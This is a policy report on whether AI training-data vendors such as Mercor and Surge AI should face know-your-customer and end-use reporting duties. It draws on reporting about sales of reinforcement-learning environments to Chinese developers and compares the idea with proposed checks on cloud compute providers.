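# Know-your-customer and end-use reporting duties for AI training-data vendors

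## What training-data vendors sell and what a know-your-customer duty is

Training-data vendors sell AI developers material for training models to do a job. The best known are Surge AI, Mercor, Scale AI and Turing. They used to sell mainly hand-labelled text and pictures. They now also sell simulated workplaces where models can practise office work, and problems that lawyers, bankers and programmers write, with marking schemes for scoring the answers.

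A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is a legal duty to identify a customer, verify the identity and keep records of it. Banks have long had such duties, which are meant to make money laundering and fraud harder. Some policy writers want to extend them to data vendors. The extended duty could include an end-use report, in which the vendor tells an authority what a purchase is for and who will use it. The nearest model is a set of proposed US rules for cloud providers, which rent out computing power. No government appears to have imposed either duty on data vendors.

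### How a model learns from an environment

Most simulated workplaces are used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempt that scored well. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at vendors and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and they describe three parts of this training. A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of an office program, in which the model can click, search, run code or send messages. An expert task is a problem that a paid specialist writes, with a reference answer or marking scheme. The grader is the program, model or marking scheme that scores an attempt.

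Surge AI has published one such training loop in full. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a fictional online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and warranty policies, and 23 tools for jobs like finding an order or processing a return. They gave GLM 4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 1,000 customer-support tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one attempt did not change the records in another.

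A second language model marked each final answer against criteria that experts had written for the task. One criterion, for instance, was that the answer should identify a power supply too weak for the customer's graphics card. The reward was the share of criteria met:

r = (criteria satisfied) / (criteria in the marking scheme)

An answer that satisfies three criteria out of four earns 0.75. The training algorithm compares this score with those of other attempts at the same task. If the 16 attempts average 0.5, the attempt at 0.75 is above average, so the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in that attempt more likely. It makes steps from below-average attempts less likely. The updated model then goes back into the shop and the cycle repeats. If all 16 attempts score the same, the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the weights,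 which is why buyers care about a task's difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

After one training pass through the tasks, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.76 percent of tasks it had not seen in training, up from 25.37 percent. Its score also rose from 18.8 to 25.6 percent on Toolathlon, an outside test covering 32 software applications, most of which have little to do with customer support. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, from a single model, and Mehta and colleagues did not compare the shop with a cruder one. Still, if skills carry over like this, the subject of an order only partly indicates what the buyer's model will be able to do.

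### The products

Surge AI's training package was a bundle of files containing the tasks and marking schemes, the shop's records, the tool definitions, and a server to run them. A buyer can plug such a bundle into its own training system without needing anything more from the vendor.

The simplest environments are copies of websites. They often cost about $20,000 each, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated product costs more; one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for something like the workplace messaging program Slack. Coding environments contain software with a bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model has fixed it.

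Creating expert tasks depends more on people than on software. For the APEX-Agents task set, Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out a client project for five to ten days, writing the emails, spreadsheets and reports it would produce. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts then wrote 8 to 20 tasks for each simulated project, each with a model answer and a list of true-or-false criteria.

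Vendors also sell records of people at work. In China, one record of a user's actions in a program can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). At that price, 10,000 records cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described three ways of selling in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Most customers order custom tasks, which can cost from $50 to $10,000 each. Others buy ready-made sets that Mercor sells to several customers, and a few hire the experts by the hour. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a buyer pays four to five times as much to be the only customer.

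The end use of these goods is hard to state for two reasons. First, the same bundle can be used to train a model or to test one. Mercor published APEX-Agents as a test, yet Foody reported that training a model on 1,800 tasks from the APEX Agents dataset raised its score in corporate law from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. Second, Kourabi and Patel note that developers buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models, so an end-use statement that was true at the time of sale can be out of date a year later.

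### A sample order

In a hypothetical order, a vendor agrees to supply 500 simulated office-software environments, with 10,000 expert tasks and their graders, to a company whose parent is not named in the contract. If each environment is built separately, a realistic price starts at about $12 million, the figure used in this example. At $20,000 each, 500 simple copies of office software would cost $10 million. The tasks would add between $2 million and $20 million, at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted.

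The lower price might suit a different product. Nearly all the simulated projects in APEX-Agents run on the same nine programs and differ mainly in their files, and 500 sets of files would presumably cost far less than 500 pieces of software. People in the trade use "environment" for both. A law that based its reporting threshold (the size or type of transaction that triggers a report) on the number of environments would have to define the term.

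The order is large but not extraordinary. It contains ten times as many tasks as Mehta and colleagues used, and most of the contracts Barber and Denain heard of were worth six or seven figures a quarter. But Foody said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor alone.

### What the vendor knows about the buyer

A vendor learns from the contract who signs and who pays. In the sample order, the vendor gets a company name, an address and a bank account, and can complete the sale without finding out who owns the company.

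The specification is much more informative because it sets out which occupations and programs the tasks must cover, how long and difficult they should be, and what format the buyer wants. The vendor can learn still more about the buyer's model when setting the difficulty. Foody described Mercor's staff and software checking ten attempts by the model that a project is meant to improve, which would show them where that model fails. 虎嗅网 reports that vendors and developers design some datasets together.

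A security breach at Mercor gave some idea of how much information about customers a vendor accumulates. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed the breach to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to The Next Web (2026), the breach may have exposed customers' criteria for selecting data, their labelling protocols and their training strategies. The developers' alarm makes sense only if Mercor held this information, whether or not outsiders obtained it.

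Vendors learn less from some sales. Some developers keep their own environments and ask the vendor only for reasoning data to a set specification, according to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. Within a vendor, some people also know less about the customer than others. A Mercor worker described in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), wrote questions and marking schemes without learning whose model she was training or why; her managers spoke only of "the client". Once the bundle is on the buyer's machines, the vendor mostly can't see how it is used. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard even to say how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing worked examples.

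A vendor can usually describe what it sold in great detail, and can often infer what skill the buyer wanted a model to learn. It knows what happened after the sale only if the buyer tells it.

### The parts of a know-your-customer duty

In banking, KYC is part of a wider practice called customer due diligence. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, describes this as gathering information about who is using a service and why, to reduce the risk of financial crime. It has several parts, which the sample order illustrates.

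*Identification* means collecting the customer's legal name, registration number and address, and the names of the people entitled to sign for it. *Verification* means checking those details against a source the customer does not control, such as an official company register. A vendor could do both for the sample buyer in an afternoon and still know little, because a genuine company can exist only to buy for another.

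The third part of the check is therefore to establish *beneficial ownership*, meaning which person or company ultimately owns or controls the customer. If a holding company owns the sample buyer, and a large AI developer owns the holding company, the developer is the beneficial owner, even though the contract doesn't name it. This is usually the most laborious part of the check, since each owner in the chain may be in a different country with a different register.

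*Continuing checks* are needed after the first sale because a customer's ownership may change, or a buyer that began with a few hundred spreadsheet tasks may return for something quite different. To notice such changes, the vendor needs to know what is normal for that customer (banks call this a risk profile) and keep *records* of earlier sales for comparison. The last part is the *suspicious activity report*, which a bank sends to the authorities when a transaction does not fit what the customer has told it. BlueDot's example from cloud computing is a developer that uses far more computing power than its stated project requires. A data vendor might grow suspicious of a buyer that says it is building a booking assistant but orders tasks in breaking into computer networks.

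*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes a shorter list of duties for data vendors. Vendors would collect identifying information, verify it through independent sources and keep secure records of customers and transactions. Regulators would set the transaction size at which the duty begins. The paper's summary of the proposal adds that vendors would disclose customers' identities to the government, which banks doing ordinary checks do only when something looks wrong.

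### Identity, end use, licences and bans

A vendor may know who its customer is but not how the customer will use the data, or the reverse. A vendor that sells to OpenAI knows its customer but may not know which model the tasks will train. The specification in the sample order leaves little doubt that someone wants a model that can operate office software, but it is unclear who. An end-use report has to cover both the purpose and the end user, the organisation that finally uses the data, which may not be the one that signed the contract. Unlike suspicious activity reports, end-use reports are routine. The vendor would file one for every sale above the threshold, however respectable the buyer.

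Under a reporting duty, the vendor still decides whether to sell. The sample order goes ahead, and an authority learns of it before or after delivery, depending on the rule. Under a licensing duty, the vendor must wait for permission, which the authority can refuse or attach conditions to. A ban makes the sale unlawful whatever the vendor reports. Waiting would be a heavy burden in this trade because orders arrive suddenly and can end just as suddenly. The Mercor worker in 凤凰网's account saw her project stop two days after she joined it.

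Proposals often combine these instruments. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) would ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers. For every other buyer, the vendor would have to establish who really owns the customer and what the data will train, and would be liable for ignoring obvious warning signs. This adds an end-use inquiry to KYC and leaves the judgement to the vendor rather than an authority. Hausenloy and colleagues keep three measures separate: customer identification, reporting of datasets by vendors and developers, and licences for access to dangerous datasets.

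### Two aims

The two proposals also have different purposes. Hausenloy and colleagues worry about developers who build dangerous models covertly, and see private data sales as one place where such work is hard to detect. For today's products, the aim would be to find undeclared development of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Dagher wants to keep American training data from Chinese developers. Some of them already buy it, and Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is planning an office in Asia partly to win more of them as customers.

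To find undeclared development, an authority needs reports on domestic as well as foreign buyers, and on the number, skills and difficulty of the tasks they buy. It would also have to combine reports from several vendors, because a buyer can split an order among them. The size of a purchase is a rough clue to the training run behind it. Foody's run on 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of computing power. At that rate, the sample order's 10,000 tasks would need under $3 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the vendor Mechanize of about $2,400 a task, which would raise the total to $24 million. A report that arrives some weeks after delivery could still help find undeclared development, since training and later purchases go on for months.

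The same report would come too late to keep data from barred buyers. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that anyone can copy data without limit at almost no cost, and a vendor cannot recall a bundle that has reached the wrong company. The vendor therefore has to check before delivery, concentrating on who owns the buyer and who will use the data. The number of tasks hardly matters, and a domestic buyer with a clear chain of owners could be fully exempt. Dagher also counts on rewards for whistleblowers in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors, but contractors who know the buyer only as "the client" would have little to report. For the sample order, the vendor would need the parent company's name before delivering the first environment.

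## Market reporting: who buys from the vendors

Training-data vendors seldom say who their customers are. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists who saw company documents or private messages, or talked to people in the industry. Journalists have learned the most about Mercor, because the technology news site The Information obtained one of that vendor's financial documents in July 2026.

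### Mercor's accounts

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of a report by The Information, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91 percent of the $614 million came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. The main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta was also a customer until it paused its contracts after the security breach in March.

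The $614 million is gross revenue, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. Environments may account for little of the total, since Mercor only bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them, in July. A legal reporting threshold based on contract value would therefore mostly measure experts' pay.

Dagher argues that customer checks would be easier for data vendors than for AI companies with millions of users, because vendors have only a few, well-known customers. The 91 percent figure supports this for Mercor today, and the identities of companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind are easy to verify.

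The buyers behind the remaining 9 percent are harder to identify. They spent about $55 million in six months, enough for four orders the size of the $12 million sample order. Mercor's fundraising documents list some financial companies as customers, including Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp. A company quietly building autonomous agents could also be in this group, and its purchases wouldn't look unusual beside a bank's.

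Mercor also expects the group of buyers to grow. It told investors that AI start-ups and large ordinary companies would bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share would fall below a third by 2030. Companies raising money tend to make hopeful forecasts, and this one would reassure investors worried about reliance on a few big customers. If it proves right, though, the short customer list in Dagher's argument will be long within a few years.

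Much less is known about the other vendors. Surge AI has contracts with a majority of the most valuable AI developers, according to Contrary Research's company profile *Surge AI*. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. If that is right, an authority could see most of the trade by collecting customer lists from four firms. Mercor evidently has such a list, since it broke down its revenue by customer type for its own accounts. The public saw that breakdown only because a reporter obtained a document.

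### The $500 million estimate

Anna Tong reported in Forbes on August 5, 2026, that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies.

According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got the figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The executives presumably knew what their own companies spent, but they could only have estimated what the other four spent.

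Many later sources repeat the estimate, sometimes in a slightly stronger form. Dagher, for instance, writes "over $500 million". These sources trace back to the same two entrepreneurs, so they are not additional evidence for the estimate.

The total also covers much more than environments. EconoTimes notes that Forbes was describing data-labelling services in general and gave no separate amount for environments, so the total could include hand-labelled text, expert tasks and hourly work by specialists. It leaves out vendors outside the United States, including China's own vendors and the Australian company Appen, which increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information.

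For comparison, Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such data. By that estimate, six Chinese companies would be spending half as much with American vendors as one leading developer spends in total.

The vendors' own sales offer a partial check. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, in *The $500M Side Door*, retells the Forbes report in some detail. Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, and the vendor AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor's revenue was rising, so the second quarter probably brought in around $350 million of the half-year total. Two percent of that is $7 million, or $28 million over a year:

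0.02 × $350 million × 4 = $28 million

If AfterQuery's recurring revenue is an annual figure, as is usual, the two companies account for about $80 million of the $500 million, or less than a sixth. Surge AI, Turing and smaller vendors would have to be selling the other $420 million. That is possible, since Surge is one of the largest vendors, but nobody has published figures that would confirm it.

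Reporting on buyers makes heavy spending believable. 虎嗅网 reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, which used to rely on data from its own apps and in-house labelling, had moved over the past year and a half to buying large amounts of data from outside suppliers at high prices. In August it made its AI data team a top-level department that finds suppliers and checks what they deliver. But ByteDance buys worldwide, so American vendors get only part of the money.

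Forbes also reported that sales teams from the American vendors went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers, and found Chinese developers there with lists of data they wanted to buy. Tencent had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. Tencent may not have bought any of this data, but a vendor that received the request would have known who the customer was and what skills it wanted, which is most of the information an end-use report would require.

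When Forbes asked the vendors about these sales, Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge said that they do not disclose customers. None of the three denied selling to Chinese developers, and no US rule forbade it. Scale AI, by contrast, gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds. No law required it to do so, and it evidently knew who the buyer was.

Roko's Basilisk argues that vendors can't afford to follow Scale's example because part of their business depends on Chinese sales. That is hard to believe of Mercor, where those sales are 2 percent of revenue. The argument is stronger for ready-made datasets, which cost almost nothing to resell. A vendor that keeps a third of its revenue after paying experts could keep nearly all of the price of a resold dataset, so Chinese sales may make up a larger share of its profits than of its revenue.

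### What the Chinese developers bought

On November 11, 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published the most detailed reporting on environments. It named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. According to EconoTimes, the work and the evidence for it varied by company, and ChinaTalk did not say that all nine had sold environments.

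The clearest case is Mercor's business with Alibaba. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages pointing to purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the goods. For the other eight companies, the list by itself shows only that ChinaTalk found some connection.

The evidence about Surge is weaker. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that it believed Surge had sold environments to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. It also believed that the environments had done much to improve the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Dagher, who wants to ban such sales, quotes this as an example of what experts had "long speculated". Even if the sales took place, outsiders would struggle to tell how much of a model's improvement came from one supplier's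 environments.

A vendor's published experiments with a model are also not evidence that it sold data to the model's developer. Surge trained Z.ai's GLM 4.6 in its fictional computer shop. In September, Mercor published a guide in which it trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks that specialists had prepared. The share of 480 test tasks that the model solved on a single attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. Z.ai and Alibaba release the weights of these models for anyone to download, so Surge and Mercor could have run both experiments without contacting the Chinese companies.

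ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could teach models skills with both civilian and military uses, but it did not establish that any of the reported sales were in those fields. It added that coding practice does not necessarily make a model good at breaking into computers. The public record shows that Tencent requested cybersecurity data and that Mercor reportedly sold coding environments to Alibaba, but it contains no confirmed sale of anything more dangerous.

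No one has traced the data after delivery, when even the vendor usually loses track of it. A reporting duty that relied on vendors alone would have the same gap. The authority would have to ask the buyer how the data was used, and a buyer in China could decline to answer.

### McCaul's demand and the Chinese reply

The Forbes report reached Congress within weeks. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), a New York Post article published on August 30, reported the response of Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. McCaul objected that American companies "package up our best human expertise" and sell it to firms with ties to the Chinese military. He demanded that vendors stop if they wanted US government contracts.

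The article named Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, none of which answered the Post's questions. At least two had government work. Surge had held contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor had won a federal contract in July. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes Surge's military contracts as small.

McCaul spoke of vendors that help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company", meaning one on an official US list. His wording was narrower than a call to leave China altogether, because a vendor could keep a Chinese customer that was not on the list.

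The threat may be weak, because a vendor with small army contracts and large Chinese ones would lose little by giving up the army work, and a vendor with no government work would lose nothing. A government office also can't enforce such a condition unless it knows the vendor's other customers, which these vendors don't disclose. It would have to make bidders declare their customers and the companies that own those customers, which would be a customer-disclosure duty limited to vendors that want government work.

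Two days later, the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, replied with *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026). The article did not dispute the sales. It pointed out that one vendor got only about 2 percent of its quarterly revenue from China, and presented McCaul's reaction as a sign of American anxiety. It argued that the trade follows cost and quality, since American companies are good at expert-level data and Chinese ones can label large amounts of simpler material cheaply. It said that ending the trade would raise everyone's costs and make foreign partners question American firms' reliability, and added that earlier restrictions had only strengthened China's resolve to supply itself.

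Much of this is an argument against cutting off sales. A duty to report would leave the 2 percent in place, though some Chinese buyers might still go elsewhere to stay out of US government files. The claim about self-supply is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the market, in which American companies provide the high-end work. If Chinese vendors could already match that work, developers would have less reason to bring shopping lists to Seoul.

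Beijing also treats the trade as more than commercial. According to Dagher, China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about limiting transfers of important training data out of the country.

Another objection came from Sean Cai, a data consultant in the American industry, who told Forbes that export restrictions would damage American open-source developers because only two or three companies can afford to build their own networks of experts. Cai seems to assume that foreign sales help pay for datasets that smaller American developers also buy. This objection, too, applies more to bans than to reporting, unless the paperwork became expensive enough to drive customers away.

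### The December dispute

In early December 2026, the founders of two rivals, micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, responded by confirming that the company had Chinese customers, but said they brought in less than 1 percent of revenue and denied helping anyone copy the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Куликова reports his response in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, an article on the Russian business site RB.RU that draws on Forbes.

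The critics had a commercial interest. Micro1 and Scale AI both compete with Mercor to sell training data, and both would gain if American developers stopped buying from a company that also sells to China. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reported that in February Mercor had tried to hire away Micro1's staff with what one message called an "extremely aggressive offer".

Foody's confirmation is better evidence than the accusation because the admission was awkward for Mercor. Foody confirmed on the record what had previously been based on leaked figures and unnamed sources.

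The charge of copying is harder to assess. Vendors develop methods and marking schemes on custom projects for American developers, and Roko's Basilisk says that they then reuse these to make standard packages for several buyers. A Chinese developer that buys such a package may benefit from work that OpenAI or Anthropic paid for, even if it never receives either company's files. So Foody could be right that Mercor has not helped to copy a model, and the rivals could also be right that American developers' money has helped Chinese ones. An outsider would need to see the contracts and the packages to settle the question.

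Foody's figure of less than 1 percent and the 2 percent that Forbes reported for the second quarter may both be true, because Mercor's revenue has been growing very fast. It had recently reached a rate of $1 billion a year when ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discussed the breach. According to The Information's document, the rate was $2 billion in June and was forecast to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year. If Chinese customers kept spending $28 million a year, their share would fall to 1 percent at the forecast rate, but their spending would still pay for two of the sample orders. The value of each sale is therefore a more useful basis for a reporting threshold than the share of revenue.

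The percentage also depends on who counts as a Chinese customer. Mercor could go by the company that signed the contract, the country the payment came from, or the ultimate owner. Suppose a Chinese developer bought $10 million of tasks through a reseller in another country. If Mercor sorted customers by the name on the contract, it could honestly leave that sale out of its figure. A reporter with a copy of the accounts would see the reseller's name and make the same mistake.

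Even if the leaks are accurate, they provide little evidence about sales through intermediaries. The developers that reporters have named are famous companies, some of which dealt with vendors openly enough to give them lists of what they wanted to buy. A buyer that wanted to stay hidden would be less open, and the vendor might not know who it was. Mercor's planned office in Asia may soon bring it more such cases.

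## Policy papers: the case for extending checks from compute to data

Hidden buyers are a problem for cloud providers too, and policy writers proposed customer checks for the cloud before proposing them for data. They were responding to a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. But in 2023 a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to find out who was renting them.

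### Checks on the largest cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing the gap by extending banking's know-your-customer duty to compute providers. Microsoft had already called for something similar, and the paper worked out how it could operate.

The cloud provider would check each customer above a threshold. It would establish the company's legal identity, directors and beneficial owners, compare the answers with government registers, and ask in broad terms what the computing power was for. If the customer planned to sublet, the provider would also look into the subtenants.

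The threshold would be a total number of operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of projects would have qualified. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which makes the sum easy:

total operations = number of chips × hours × operations per chip per hour

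A provider could therefore apply the threshold without looking at a customer's code or data. It would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks.

The provider would report only those large customers that fit a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government, such as companies with strong ties to a country of concern, buyers whose funding is unclear, and anyone asking for far more computing power than the leading models need. Companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, would also fit the profile.

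A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could investigate a customer and order the provider to pause or end the service. The reports would also show officials who was working on the most advanced models and help them write narrower export controls. For companies on the Entity List, Egan and Heim wanted to go beyond reporting and require a licence for any computing above the threshold.

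The policy papers acknowledge that a customer can lie about its purpose and that some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to inspect what the customer is running. Customers can also hide behind shell companies or split a project into parts that each fall below the threshold. Banks' experience with similar rules isn't encouraging. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but evasion also increased as customers split transactions to stay under the $10,000 threshold.

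### The proposal for data vendors

Hausenloy and colleagues extended the idea to data in December 2024. They thought controls on computing power left gaps, because nobody can reliably monitor how a developer uses the computing power it has, and a threshold has to keep falling as training becomes more efficient. Checks on data can happen before training starts, whereas tests of a finished model can detect something dangerous only after the model has learned it.

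Customer checks are one of about 15 measures in their paper and one of the five that they develop themselves. They would introduce the five in three phases. The first phase uses canary tokens, which are unique strings of characters that writers hide in dangerous documents so that developers can find and exclude the documents and regulators can detect their use. The second adds customer checks by vendors and dataset reporting by vendors and developers. The third, only if necessary, would require developers to filter harmful content out of their training data and protect the data from theft.

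The two duties in the second phase are meant to work together. The customer check gives the authority a buyer's name. The dataset report goes to a government auditor and covers the size, sources and composition of the data, and potentially the seller's transactions. With both, the authority could compare what vendors sold with what developers declared. If the vendor in the sample order named the buyer's parent company, and the parent's report left out the 10,000 tasks, officials would have a reason to ask about the omission.

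Hausenloy and colleagues give no figure for the threshold. Regulators would set it after assessing the risks, and it could depend on the quantity or type of data. Vendors would disclose every buyer above it, whereas under Egan and Heim's proposal cloud providers would report only high-risk cases. The data proposal would therefore give officials a more complete picture of the market, but it would also collect information about many respectable companies. Hausenloy and colleagues do not estimate the cost to vendors, but they suggest that governments could reduce it by publishing standard procedures for the whole industry.

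The paper's main concern is developers buying "immense datasets" in private. It names Scale AI and Surge AI as vendors, alongside photo agencies and online dataset marketplaces, and mentions training on human feedback, but it does not discuss reinforcement-learning environments. It treats the supply of data as a brake on AI partly because the amount a model needs grows roughly in line with computing power. That reasoning fits internet text much better than today's products. Surge improved GLM 4.6 with 1,000 tasks. A threshold designed for billions of pages would miss such a purchase, but one based on the type of data could catch it.

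Environments nevertheless strengthen the case for checking data vendors, because they help buyers whom a compute threshold would miss. Egan and Heim designed their threshold for companies that train a large model from scratch, and they accepted that smaller dangerous models would escape it. A company that wants a capable agent can now download a strong model for free and train it further on environments, as Surge did. At the lower of the earlier estimates, training on the sample order would take under $3 million of computing power, probably well below a GPT-4-sized threshold. The higher estimate, $24 million, might come close to it, because computing has become cheaper since 2023. At the lower estimate, the cloud provider would have no duty to ask questions, and the data vendor might be the only American company able to notice.

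### How data differs from compute

A duty on cloud providers works because of several features of computing power, and data shares only some of them.

A reporting duty is harder to draft for training data than for computing power, though not impossible. Computing power has a standard unit, and using more of it usually produces a more capable model, but training data has no comparable unit. A threshold of 5,000 tasks would catch a large order of spreadsheet exercises and miss 500 tasks on breaking into computer networks. Egan and Heim expected most cloud customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it. Data contracts seem to be spread more evenly, from a single $20,000 website copy to accounts worth many millions, so many ordinary contracts would be near any threshold a regulator chose.

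A data vendor knows much more about what it sells than a cloud provider does. A cloud provider can see that its chips are running but often can't tell whether the customer is training a new model or serving an old one. Egan and Heim hoped that the type of cluster and the way its chips were connected would give some clues. A vendor that writes 500 tasks on network intrusion already knows what the data covers, and it can compare the order with the customer's stated purpose before any training begins. At the time of sale, the end-use part of the duty should therefore work better for data than for computing power.

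Buyers can split an order for data more easily than an order for compute. Training depends on fast links between chips, so developers want thousands of them in one cluster, and a large run tends to be visible to a single provider. Tasks don't need to be linked this way, so the buyer in the sample order could get 1,000 from each of ten vendors and combine them on its own machines, though the result would be somewhat less consistent.

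To catch splitting, Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to exchange information about customers, possibly using a cryptographic method that shows two companies only the names on both their lists. They warned that US antitrust law might restrict such exchanges between competitors. Data vendors would also be reluctant to cooperate, since they try to hire each other's staff and publicly attack each other's customer lists. It makes more sense for each data vendor to report to an authority that compares the reports, as Hausenloy and colleagues' version would allow.

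If the aim is to keep data from barred buyers, the most serious difference between data and compute is that data can be copied. Egan and Heim preferred controls on cloud access to controls on chips partly because a provider can switch off access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. Delivered data can't be recalled either, and it is harder to control than a chip because any number of people can hold copies, while a chip has one owner at a time. A cloud provider can stop a training run if it discovers partway through that the customer lied, but a vendor that has already delivered the data can only refuse the next order.

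Copying of data matters less for finding undeclared development, because the first purchase still produces a report, even if the buyer later shares the data and the report names only one of several users.

Resale is harder to monitor for data than for compute. When a cloud customer sublets its computing power, the provider still runs the machines and counts the hours. A data vendor has no role in its customer's resale of a dataset and may never learn of it. A law could put the same duty on resellers, including the online marketplaces that Hausenloy and colleagues count among the vendors. That would help with resellers who do business openly, but a company set up to disguise the real buyer is unlikely to file an honest report.

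Developers can also have their own models write tasks and mark the answers instead of buying data. In 2024, Hausenloy and colleagues thought that such synthetic data could not yet replace human work but might in the long run, and that a developer could then produce it in secret. A reporting duty on sellers can't reveal data that a developer makes itself, so this is the most damaging difference between data and compute for an authority looking for undeclared development.

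Computing power has the same kind of problem, because the largest technology companies own their data centres rather than renting them. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might have to keep similar records of their internal use. But a folder of synthetic tasks is harder to detect than a data centre, which is a large building that uses a lot of electricity.

For now, the cost of making good data limits how much developers can avoid checks on data vendors by generating their own. According to Dagher, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company spends more on tokens, the units AI developers use to charge for their models, than on its own employees. A developer that switched from buying data to generating it would need extra computing power. If it rented that power, a check on cloud providers might detect some of the activity that the check on data vendors missed, which is a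 reason to have both.

### Are environments built to order easier to track?

Developers order data repeatedly, as Dagher notes in explaining how a few vendors built their expertise. They train a model, find out what it still can't do, and go back to the vendor for new simulated workplaces, better graders and different experts. Each order gives the vendor another chance to check who the customer is, whereas the seller of a static dataset has only one chance, before the sale. If the vendor finds that a customer has lied, it can refuse further orders.

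Later orders are valuable because a developer needs harder tasks once its model solves the existing ones on every attempt. A leaked copy of last year's environments would therefore be of little use to a leading developer, but it might be ideal for a weaker one whose model solves a few percent of the tasks. If the rules exist to slow down developers who are behind, old copies are a bigger problem than their age suggests.

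A vendor may also reuse an environment it built to order, or sell a standard package several times. According to EconoTimes, Forbes reported that such ready-made data may save Chinese developers time in testing how to train their models. If a vendor has sold the same package to six companies and a seventh turns out to have it, the sales records won't show who passed it on. The vendor could borrow the idea of canary tokens and mark each copy, for instance by giving the imaginary customers in a simulated shop different names in each buyer's copy. A buyer who suspected this could change the names with a short program.

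Vendors could recover most of the advantages of the cloud by keeping the environments on their own servers. The buyer's model would connect over the internet, attempt the tasks there and receive its scores, and the vendor would have a meter to read. If the buyer in the sample order made 16 attempts at each task, as Surge did in its experiment, a single pass through the material would appear as

10,000 tasks × 16 attempts = 160,000 attempts

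and the vendor could end access before the pass was complete. It would also see whether the customer was training a model or merely testing one, since a test needs far fewer attempts.
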